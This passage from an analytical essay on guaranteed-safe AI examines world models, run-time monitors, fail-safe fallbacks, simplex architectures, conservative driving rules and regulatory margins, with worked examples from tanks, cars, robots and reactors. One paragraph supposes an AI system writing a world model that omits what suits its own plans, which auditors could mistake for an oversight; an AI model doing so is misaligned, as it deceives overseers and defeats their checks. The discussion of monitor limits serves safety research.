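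Sanjit Seshia has suggested starting from the system's own sensors, an approach he calls introspective environment modelling. The engineer tries to derive, from the system itself, conditions on the sensor readings that would be enough to keep it safe. She then does not have to list every object in the world, since fog, rain and a dirty lens matter only through their effect on the image. Hsieh and colleagues did much the same for a lane-keeping car, working backwards from its controller to the estimates it could tolerate. Conditions on readings are also easy to monitor during operation.

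This works well when a reading could have many causes, but not when a hazard leaves the readings unchanged. If the wire is too thin for the drone's camera, the image is the same with or without it. The broken arm at the crossing produces the same signal as an intact one. To conclude anything about the road from a switch, the engineer still needs a claim about how the two are connected in the real world.

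### AI as an author and as an attacker

Defenders of the approach expect AI to make modelling easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which people could read and correct. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges, and warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations. An AI system could in principle avoid this by weighing every possible theory against the data, but the exact calculation is too large, so it would have to approximate.

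Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs but doubts it will help enough with models, because experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing models of the necessary kind. He thinks expert-level AI would only add more experts, and that anything stronger would arrive too late to help. His claim about timing looks less certain now than it did in 2024, as ARIA's change of plan suggests, but that change does not show that AI can write a containing model of anything physical.

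An AI-written model would also be difficult to check for omissions. An auditor can check whether each line is true, but this won't reveal a wire that the model leaves out. If the same AI system writes the model and then acts in the environment it describes, an omission that suits the system's plans would be especially worrying, and the auditor could not easily tell it from an ordinary oversight.

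AI may be more useful for attacking models, because a successful attack is easy to confirm. When Revizor reports a leak, an engineer can check it by running the program on the chip, without having to trust the tool. The same goes for specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a verified program and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably leaves something out. An AI system could propose such changes, along with events the modelers had not considered, and people would only have to judge the results.

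How much this helps depends on how quickly someone can try the attacks on the real system. The 2025 tool ran between 60 and 700 test cases a second on real processors, and mistakes did no harm. A railway can't test a town's drivers that quickly or safely, and testing in a simulated town would reveal only the behaviour that the simulation allows.

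## Checking the model during operation and falling back

An engineer who cannot confirm containment beforehand can still use a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether the system's behaviour so far is in the model. When a check fails, a *fallback controller* takes over, usually a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately.

A monitor on a physical machine has to detect a problem before the safety requirement is violated. An alarm that sounds when a train enters an open crossing comes too late. A departure from the model is a good candidate to monitor, because the proof covers everything up to that point.

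### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors of this kind from verified models. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the net inflow f. In the model, the controller may choose any f from −1 to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. Even at the highest rate, the level rises by at most m − x before the next measurement, so the model tank never overflows.

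The monitor compares each measurement with the one before and checks whether the model could have got from the old state to the new one. In the authors' logic, this is a formula stating that some run of the model connects the two states. The formula contains a loop and a differential equation, so it takes too long to evaluate during operation, and a theorem prover simplifies it in advance. The prover replaces the loop with a single round, solves the differential equation, and puts in the measured flow and the elapsed time t. Whatever it can prove for all states drops out. For the tank, these checks remain:

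- the flow is between −1 and (m − x)/ε;
- the new level equals x + f·t;
- t is between 0 and ε;
- neither level is negative.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies safety rules for self-driving cars, describes checking the model during operation as finishing the proof at run time, with real measurements in place of the variables.

By the central theorem, the current state is safe if the tank started in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements has passed the check. Each passed check means that a run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. Joined together, these runs form a single run of the model from the start to the present, and the original proof covers all such runs. Passing every check therefore establishes containment for this one behaviour up to now, but not for the next two seconds.

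The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any forbidden command with one known to be safe, so the controller itself can be unverified. The *prediction monitor* checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next measurement even if the water did not behave quite as modelled. Suppose the maximum level is 1, the current level is 0.9, and the controller measures every 2 seconds. The model allows an inflow of up to 0.05 per second. If a faulty valve lets in another 0.05 per second, the level would reach 1.1 by the next measurement, and the model monitor would report the fault only after the tank had overflowed. A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.05 per second permits no inflow at this level, so the level stays at or below 1 even with the faulty valve.

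Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with the same maximum level and interval. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor triggered draining instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, water flowed in 0.05 per second faster than commanded. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, and draining kept the tank safe, though only because the disturbance was small. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed this disturbance.

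The guarantee holds only if the proof allows the starting state and the monitor measures every variable that the model changes at least once every ε seconds. Other variables, such as the water's temperature, may vary freely if the model, the requirement and the checks do not mention them. Someone must also know a limit on how far the real water flow can depart from the model between measurements. Without one, the authors write, the system is unsafe "no matter how hard a controller tries". This limit is also a containment claim, but a much smaller one, because the engineer has to defend only an error of at most 0.05 over the next 2 seconds instead of a model of everything the tank can do.

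Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy the exact equation for the new level. The engineer therefore adds sensor error, clock drift and flow error to the model, and the monitor checks whether any true values within those limits fit the readings. This allowance can hide a slow leak. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by 0.1, the valves are closed, and three readings in a row are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A constant level of 0.58 fits the first two readings and one of 0.72 fits the last two, so both pairs pass. But no constant level fits all three, so the model runs that fit each pair cannot be joined into one, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor therefore has to track which true levels fit all the readings so far. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to such cases, in which the variables that determine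 whether the model is accurate often cannot be measured.

The monitors take little computation to run. In 2016 the prover automatically produced controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a speed limiter and a ground robot, and the largest had 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Monitors for the whole model were harder to produce. The one for the speed limiter had 19,850 operations and took hundreds of manual proof steps. Only the tank had a prediction monitor. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) later extended the proofs to the executable program, so that only the physical environment had to be checked during operation, and was tested on off-the-shelf robot hardware.

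### Cars that keep a way out

Draining is always available to the tank's controller, but whether a car has a safe fallback depends on where everybody else is. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich therefore verifies the car's plans while it drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an early version on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In its later form, the method goes through these steps in each planning cycle:

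1. An ordinary motion planner, which nobody has to verify, proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier computes the set of places that each other road user could occupy at each moment, using the reachable-set methods described earlier.
3. It looks for a *fail-safe trajectory* that leaves the proposed one after a short time, avoids all of these sets, and ends where the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example at a standstill.
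4. If it finds one, the car follows the proposed trajectory for that short time and stores the fail-safe one. Otherwise it carries out the fail-safe trajectory stored in the previous cycle.

Suppose a van drives at 10 metres per second towards a spot where a pedestrian might step into the road. It plans twice a second and can stop in 8.3 metres by braking at 6 m/s². A plan to drive on for another half second and then brake takes 13.3 metres. The verifier accepts this plan when the van is 20 metres away and again at 15. At 10 metres it rejects the plan, so the van follows the stored trajectory, braking to a stop 1.7 metres short of the spot. If the pedestrian has walked away by then, the set of places she could reach no longer includes the road, and the van drives on.

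Because the sets start from measured positions and cover only a few seconds, they are much smaller than any an engineer could prove for the street in advance. They still depend on assumptions about people. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Christian Pek and others in the Munich group, presents a method that guarantees *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Other people can still cause one, for instance by driving into the back of a stationary car.

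The study used recorded traffic, with scenarios that included a left turn at a busy junction and a jaywalking pedestrian, according to the online magazine Inverse. Althoff told Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, that simulations built from drives through Munich showed no accidents, no loss of driving performance, and a safe stop in emergencies. But recorded road users don't react to the car and may never do what the model leaves out, so these results are better evidence that the safety layer is practical than that its sets contain everything people do. The group has also run more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. Even if none ended in an accident, a hundred tests could only rule out accident rates above about 3% per test, so the case for safety depends mainly on the sets.

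Pek writes that earlier verification methods were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more, and that many had no alternative plan ready when a situation was unsafe. Computing time also varies with the number of road users nearby. Gruber and Althoff's method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a coarse model that gives a quick, conservative answer, then refines the model while time remains. If the verifier runs out of time, the car falls back on its stored trajectory, so a slow computer causes unnecessary braking but does not make the car unsafe.

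### Black-box simplex

Since the 1990s, engineers have paired an unverified controller with a trusted one in an arrangement called *Simplex*. An advanced controller runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a baseline controller before the machine reaches a state where the baseline controller could not keep it safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classical version, in which engineers certify both the decision module and the baseline controller beforehand. Engineers have no direct way to build such a pair for nonlinear systems.

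*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it. The decision module checks the combined sequence in a model of the machine. The sequence passes only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that no disturbance in the model can make it fail, even if the machine repeats the last command forever. If it passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the machine. Otherwise, the module sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

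The proof is an induction like the one for the car. The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence stored. That sequence remains permanently safe after its first command is carried out, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The machine therefore stays safe in the model even if both controllers are wrong or crash. A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem therefore shows that the advanced controller's commands always go through if that controller always leaves a way to recover, the baseline controller always finds it, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

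Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents this architecture as an answer to critics who say that proofs about AI systems will cover only short periods. Ammann argues that the verifier only has to show, over as few as two time steps, that the system will still be able to recover. This is right about the advanced controller, but the short check works only if the recovery ends in a state that stays safe forever, which has to be established separately. That state can be a car standing at the roadside or, as Mehmood and colleagues suggest, a group of fast aircraft flying in circles that do not intersect.

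A stored list of commands also can't react to what happens. The drone beside the mast stays within 2 metres of its hover point forever if its controller corrects for each gust. If it follows a fixed list of commands, three 1-metre gusts in a row can push it 3 metres, far enough to hit the mast 2.5 metres away. The reachable sets for stored commands therefore grow with each step, which limits the length of the sequences the decision module can accept.

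A test of the design used a learned baseline controller for a group of simulated F-16s. Its neural networks were based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier, which was designed for two aircraft at a time. The advanced controller flew every aircraft straight across a circle, so that all of them would meet in the middle. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, while a near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 feet.

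| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe without help but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-box simplex kept the aircraft much closer to their direct routes.

With fifteen aircraft, the margin over the requirement was half a foot. The decision module checked each sequence by simulating a single future without wind or sensor error, so the proof covers only that simulation, not real gusts. The gap between 1,500 and 500 feet would absorb considerable error, but nobody has shown how much error to expect. A separate experiment with seven simulated robots used zonotopes to account for disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft model is much slower.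 It simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating one minute for fifteen aircraft takes about 16 seconds unless several processors share the work, but the system makes a decision every 2 seconds.

The decision module also never checks whether its model is right. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model, and note that conventional control theory does too. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives this as the difference between the two approaches, since ModelPlex checks both the controller's commands and the physical behaviour against the model. An engineer could use both, with a ModelPlex monitor to detect departures from the model and stored sequences to respond.

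### When the alarm comes too late

In the barrier example, falling back safely depends on timing. Suppose a switch reports when the arm is down, and the motor jams as soon as the controller orders the arm down. The model allows the arm up to 6 seconds, so nothing contradicts the model until that time has passed. The controller then has 1 second left before it would release the train. That is enough, because the train is standing still and the controller only has to withhold the release command.

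Suppose the railway stops holding trains and instead sends the order 7 seconds before a train travelling at 20 metres per second reaches the crossing. When the monitor detects the jam, the train is 20 metres away. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres to stop, so it runs onto the open crossing even though the monitor worked correctly. For the fallback to succeed, the order has to go out at least 16 seconds before the train would arrive at full speed. The monitor needs 6 of those seconds to detect the jam, and the train must start braking 200 metres from the crossing, which is 10 seconds away at full speed.

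A more cautious model makes detection slower. If the engineer allowed up to 10 seconds for closing, the jam would go unnoticed for that long, and the order would have to go out 20 seconds ahead. A sensor for the arm's angle would give an earlier warning, but only if the model also includes a minimum speed for the arm.

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper separates two kinds of failure. If the controller chooses a bad command, the monitor can discard it before it takes effect, and they prove that the system stays safe. If the physical world departs from the model, their theorem applies only when the fallback takes over as soon as the departure begins. But measurements reveal the departure only after it has happened, when, they write, "there is no way of reverting time".

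Detection is even slower when the model contains probabilities, because a single event rarely contradicts it. If the drone's model gives a 1% chance per flight of a dangerous gust and the true chance is 3%, the railway needs a few hundred flights to tell the difference. During those flights, the drone is three times as likely to meet such a gust as its proof assumes.

### Falling back in the conditions that broke the model

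A monitor can use only what the sensors measure, so it would miss the wire by the mast and the broken arm at the crossing. Even when a measurement would reveal the problem, the system may not get it until the fallback has begun. The van's verifier assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the road is icy and the van can brake at only 2 m/s², it cannot measure this until it brakes hard. In the pedestrian example, it starts its emergency stop 10 metres away from her, needs 25 metres, and hits her at almost 28 kilometres per hour. The proposed trajectory and the fail-safe one both fail because they rely on the same assumption about the road.

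An engineer can reduce this risk by verifying the fallback under harsher assumptions than the normal plan. But if the verifier assumed braking of only 2 m/s² for every emergency stop, the van would need 30 clear metres ahead to continue at 10 m/s, so it would have to slow down on most streets. Another option is a fallback that does not depend on the doubtful assumption, such as a stationary train staying where it is.

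Ammann relies on monitoring to guard against errors in the world model. When observations depart from the model, the system falls back on a more conservative policy, "restoring the safety of the system". The table-tennis robot, for example, would switch to a backup controller when the ball comes off the rubber in a way that the three springs cannot reproduce. But where the first departure can be fatal, the fallback may come too late. Ammann's 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI places run-time monitoring under human-AI interaction, where it is meant to alert people to safety-relevant anomalies. That suits slow changes such as a wearing motor, but a person cannot respond within the one second that the crossing allows.

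Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This limits how long an undetected error can do damage, if the system can be switched off safely. Many systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a grid controller that shuts down leaves the grid without control.

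Falling back can't undo some actions. A controller that has released a chemical into a river can close the valve but can't recover the chemical, and an AI system can't take back a password it has published. Such actions have to be checked before they are taken, as in the gatekeeper that ARIA originally planned. The verifier then has to rely on the model's prediction alone, because the outcome can't be measured until after the action. Monitoring earlier, reversible actions gives some evidence about whether the model is accurate, but a new kind of action may depend on parts of the model that those actions didn't test.

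## What excess conservatism costs

A barrier model that allows any closing time is sure to include the real barrier's behavior, but the verifier would then reject every hold, however long, and no train could run.

### Safe actions that the verifier rejects

An over-approximation can make the verifier reject actions that are safe in reality, because the model has behaviours that the real system doesn't. For the barrier, these actions are the holds between 4 and 6 seconds. Widening a model can add to these rejected actions but can't remove any, because any action that is safe in the wider model is also safe in the narrower one.

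The harm from excess conservatism depends on what people want to do. If the railway is happy with a 7-second hold, the extra width does no harm.

Nobody can compute exactly how much is lost to excess conservatism, because that would take a complete list of the actions that are really safe, and with that list the model would be unnecessary. Engineers use substitute measures instead. Methods that fit models to measurements minimise the size of the reachable sets, which is easy to compute, but a smaller set helps only if it lets the verifier accept something new. Astrée's developers counted false alarms, but that count depends on what people submit for checking. Once designers learn that the verifier rejects short holds, they stop proposing them, so the false alarms stop even though the trains still wait. Lost speed or output is closest to what operators care about, but measuring it requires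 a comparison with some other way of doing the job.

A controller that goes unused because its bound is too loose can still lead to harm, depending on what people use in its place. Dalrymple's view that such a controller does no damage ignores this. If a verifier keeps a good automated car off the road, its passengers will travel with a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving.

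### The safe distance between two cars

Their paper, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. They first reject a stronger requirement, absolute safety, which allows an action only if no accident can follow it. A car with others on every side has no such action, because any of them could swerve into it. Forbidding this situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot", because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes.

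RSS instead requires that a car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else. Its simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The follower takes a response time ρ to react, may still be accelerating during that time, and then brakes at a rate that it can always achieve. The safe gap is

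d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + ρ·a)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or 0 if this is negative. Here v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, a is the most the follower accelerates while responding, b is the least it then brakes, and B is the most the leader brakes. The first three terms are the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the leader covers.

Comparing stopping points is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. While the follower is slower, the gap grows. After the speeds match, the leader is slower because B is larger than b, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop.

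Whenever the gap is less than d, the follower must start braking at b or harder within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. An induction over these braking episodes shows that the follower never hits the leader. *Slow Down, Move Over* verifies the rule formally, so the open question is which parameter values to use.

Suppose a van follows a car and both drive at 30 metres per second. The parameter values and results below are illustrative and don't come from the paper. For the first row, the formula gives a safe gap of 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. The traffic figures assume 5-metre vehicles that all keep exactly the safe gap.

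| Van's response time, acceleration and braking | Leader's hardest braking | Safe gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s, 3 m/s², 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| 1 s, 3 m/s², 4 m/s² | may stop dead | 168 m | 630 |
| 0.5 s, 2 m/s², 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 0.5 s, 2 m/s², 6 m/s² | may stop dead | 95 m | 1,080 |

Other drivers are also more likely to pull into a gap of 111 metres than a shorter one. If a car pulls in 55 metres ahead at the van's speed, the van has to brake to about 24 metres per second before the gap is safe again, and the traffic behind it has to slow down too.

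The difference between 111 and 39 metres comes entirely from the van's reaction time and braking, which its manufacturer can measure and improve. The leader's braking is harder to determine, because the van cannot inspect other cars' brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a larger B covers more real situations but leads to extremely defensive driving. If B is infinite, the van must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes driving in normal traffic impossible.

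But a value of 8 metres per second squared can be too low. If the leader has good tyres and brakes at 10, a van that kept the 39-metre gap may hit it at 42 kilometres per hour. A leader that runs into a stationary lorry stops even faster.

The rule's other assumptions also exclude events that are clearly possible. On a road with one lane each way, any oncoming car could cross the centre line a moment before it passes. If the van's model included this, the verifier would never let the van pass an oncoming car. RSS therefore over-approximates only what one can reasonably expect other drivers to do, so it can guarantee only that the van will not be at fault.

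### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. So far, the engineering association IEEE has done part of this work with an industry standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard gives a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers have to consider in their safety models. The overview describes a choice between assuming that a road user could jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice and going by experience of what is foreseeable.

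A standard of this kind specifies which behaviours a model must address, but the size of the gap depends on the numerical values used. IEEE (2024) describes a companion document with approaches for identifying and validating values that suit a given scenario, which suggests that developers still choose many of them themselves.

An IEEE status report (2022) lists an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber, and the outgoing chair had taken a new position at Intel, which owned Mobileye. People at such companies know the subject well, and a standard written without them might be unworkable, but their employers also gain from smaller gaps.

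### The frozen robot

Cautious models of people can stop a robot altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, showed that in complex enough surroundings, existing planners classify every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* explains that one cause is overly conservative predictions for the people nearby, which together cover every route.

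The sets grow quickly. Someone who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a disc of 28 square metres after two seconds. The part of a cafeteria where Trautman later tested robots measured 20 square metres, so one person in the middle could reach nearly all of it in that time.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better prediction does not solve the problem of a robot finding no way through a crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, it would find no path through a group approaching shoulder to shoulder. Real people make room for each other, and often for a robot, so a model in which people ignore the robot predicts collisions that they would in fact avoid.

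Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, comparing several planners over 488 six-metre robot runs through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

One planner steered a robot straight for the goal, only at speeds it calculated to be safe. It had no unsafe runs, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped moving forward. A second planner predicted each person's path separately and was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. A third, which modelled the robot and the people as making room for each other, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs.

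The 63% is surprising because one would expect excess caution to slow the robot, not make it less safe. The researchers think this planner had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd, which weakens the result. But 63% against 19% is a large difference, and it came from treating people as obstacles that never react.

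Later planners freeze less. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts where it might get stuck and steers around that zone. In difficult scenarios, the paper reports over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods and success rates up to 50% higher. But these improvements come without a safety proof, and the assumption that people will make room is not cautious, because someone looking at a phone may keep walking straight ahead.

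Fail-safe planning, as in the Munich cars, reduces the problem without this assumption, because the machine only has to be able to stop before it hits anyone. But a robot using it would still make little progress in the cafeteria. The robot there needed half a second to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in that time, so it could move only when nobody was within about 0.8 metres. At 0.55 people per square metre, on average one person is within that distance.

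In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann similarly considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. Better candidates include electricity grids and supply chains.

### A virus test that also rejects medicines

In the same essay, Ammann gives an example where the rejected actions are especially valuable. She argues that we can guarantee a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. A checker could clear only the viruses that pass this test and treat all others as dangerous. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation and concedes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

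A gene therapy has to get into cells to work, and many use a modified virus to do so. A safety test that rejects samples for having this ability would therefore reject these treatments. It might clear 99% of harmless samples and still block most gene therapies, so its average false-alarm rate would be a poor measure of the harm its false alarms do.

Ammann considers a related test, which measures how readily a sequence's products bind to human cells, too broad because it would also flag useful drugs. As a second step, she proposes developing antibodies against each potential threat and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. This would let more medicines through, but safety would then depend on a new empirical claim, that the antibodies work and reach patients in time.

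### Removing false behaviours without losing real ones

For programs, there is a way to reduce the cost without giving up containment. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated it as a loop:

1. Check the requirement in a coarse model that contains the program. If it holds there, it holds for the program.
2. If it fails, take the *counterexample*, a run of the model that violates the requirement, and try to replay it in the program.
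3. If the replay succeeds, the program has a real fault.
4. If the replay fails, add enough detail to the model to exclude this run, and check again.

Suppose several trains can be on the stretch of track at the crossing. The controller's program adds 1 to a count when a train enters the stretch, subtracts 1 when a train leaves, and raises the arm only when the count is 0. The arm must never go up while a train is on the stretch.

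The first model records only whether a train is present and whether the arm is up. Without the count, it allows the arm to go up at any time, so the checker finds a run in which a train enters and the arm rises. This run fails when replayed in the program, where the count would be 1. The tool then makes the model also record whether the count is 0.

The next counterexample has two trains entering, one leaving and the arm rising. The model records only that the count was above 0, so subtracting 1 might give 0. In the program the count falls from 2 to 1, so the replay fails again. The tool then adds to the model whether the count equals the number of trains. Since both numbers change together, they stay equal, and the arm rises only when no train is there. The proof succeeds, although the model still does not include the count itself.

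In each refinement, the tool splits a group of program states into smaller groups and recomputes which groups can follow which. Every program state still belongs to some group, and the tool removes a step between two groups only if no state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The model therefore still includes every run of the program.

Refinement makes the model larger and takes more computing, and for programs with unbounded data the loop may never end. RWTH Aachen's *Static Program Analysis* (2011), a set of lecture slides, lists two difficulties: deciding whether a counterexample is real, and finding the detail that excludes a false one. The method can still handle industrial designs. The experiments in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) included a Fujitsu chip component with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells).

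The replay works because the tool has the program's exact text, but a physical barrier has no equivalent. If the verifier reports a failure in which the barrier takes 5.5 seconds to close, no number of trials with the real arm can show that this never happens. If the engineer removes that closing time from the model anyway, she has tightened an assumption, and the model may no longer cover everything the real barrier can do.

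She can instead refine the model against a more detailed one. If she can prove from the motor's minimum torque, the weight of the arm and the worst possible friction that closing never takes more than 5 seconds, she can remove all longer times from the model. The proof depends on the limits for torque and friction, but a technician may be able to test those more directly than the closing time on the coldest night in twenty years.

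The train count depends on a similar claim, that a sensor reports every train exactly once. The second counterexample was false only because the replay included this assumption. If the sensor misses one of two trains, the count reaches 0 too early and the arm goes up in front of the other train.

### Reactor cooling rules after 1988

US nuclear regulation is an example of an authority deliberately reducing conservatism. A reactor's emergency cooling system must keep the fuel from overheating if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes. Operators must show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), prescribed cautious methods for this calculation in a document called Appendix K.

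The Federal Register (1988) gives the NRC's reasons for changing the rule that year. Research since 1974 had shown that actual temperatures would be much lower than those calculated with the prescribed methods. The excess margin restricted the operation of some reactors, which raised the cost of electricity. The Commission also thought that inaccurate calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

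Operators could now either continue with Appendix K indefinitely or use a realistic "best-estimate" model, if they compared it with experiments and estimated and allowed for its uncertainty. The federal code still requires "a high level of probability" that the calculated result will not exceed the limits. The Commission accepted the 95th percentile as high enough.

This replaces a cautious calculation with a statement about probability. A 95% chance of staying within the limit would be far too low for a hazard that a machine meets every day, but here it applies only after a large pipe has broken. The Commission considered such breaks so unlikely that the choice of method made little difference to public risk. If, for illustration, a break happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in 200,000 reactor-years.

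One commenter called the change illegal because it was based solely on saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The Commission answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty, so they should shrink as uncertainty falls, and that money spent on unnecessary margin could do more for safety elsewhere. This argument is sound if someone actually spends the money on safety, though the Commission admitted that the safety benefits were difficult to quantify.

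The prescribed method also contained an unsafe error. One of its accepted formulas, the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, overestimated under certain conditions how well the coolant removes heat, so calculated temperatures could be too low. The Commission removed the formula from the list but let operators who already used it continue, because the rest of their calculation was cautious enough to keep the overall result on the safe side.

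This is much weaker than containment. A model that contains reality at every step stays safe when an engineer makes one step more precise, but if a large margin hides an error, trimming the margin may make the model unsafe. To guard against this, the Commission barred operators from using the formula where it gave unsafe results if their changes lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

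It also required operators to report model errors by adding up their sizes regardless of direction. Errors of 40°F one way and 30°F the other count as 70°F, not 10°F, because two large errors that mostly cancel are still a reason to doubt the model.

Estimating uncertainty requires its own expertise. In remarks published by the NRC in 1988, members of an advisory committee complained of confusion between uncertainty and probability distributions and of misuse of the term "confidence limits". They wanted professional statisticians involved, because the estimated uncertainty determines how much margin operators have to add. More than ten years later, according to the NRC, most evaluations still used Appendix K, presumably because operators who did not need the extra room a new analysis would give them had no reason to pay for one.

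### The pressure to tighten

Refinement requires a proof or a new measurement, while tightening an assumption may only require changing one number. Suppose the maker of the better van in the table lowers the assumed hardest braking of the car ahead from 8 to 6 m/s². The safe gap falls from 39 to 20 metres, and the verifier still certifies the van. But on a dry road, where tyres can supply nearly 9 m/s², an ordinary emergency stop by the car ahead now falls outside the model. A customer comparing the two certificates would not see the difference unless she checked the assumptions.

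The benefits of tightening appear at once, while the harm may take years to show. A company that adopts a smaller gap would have cars that fit into traffic better than its competitors' from the first day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a car causes an accident with probability p per hour, a test of 1/p hours has at least a 13% chance of showing none. For rare accidents, the chance is about 37%. If the smaller gap adds one fatal accident per hundred million hours, a company that drives a hundred million hours has about a 37% chance of seeing none of these added accidents.

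The Mobileye researchers say openly that one of RSS's aims is to avoid defensive driving that would block traffic and limit how widely companies can deploy automated cars. That aim is legitimate, but it gives a company a reason to prefer the more convenient of two defensible numbers, so the researchers want regulators to choose the number.

Regulators hear mostly from the industry too. Of the 21 general comments on the 1988 reactor rule, 19 came from the nuclear industry and supported the rule. One anonymous person in the industry objected that expert insiders would be afraid to comment, but the Commission dismissed the objection for lack of evidence. Operators later asked for smaller margins. In 1999 the NRC let a plant raise its power by 1% because better instruments measured the power more accurately. This is the better way to cut a margin, because the instruments reduced the real uncertainty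 before anyone reduced the allowance for it.

Ammann expects the economics to improve as developers reuse a world model and a specification for successive AI systems, which would spread the cost and substantially weaken the incentive to evade safety measures. This is plausible for the cost of building the model, but operators lose the value of rejected actions every day that a system runs, and a more capable system will propose more useful actions for the verifier to reject. Reuse also makes tightening riskier, since one number chosen for convenience in a shared model would leave the same gap in the guarantee of every system that relies on it.
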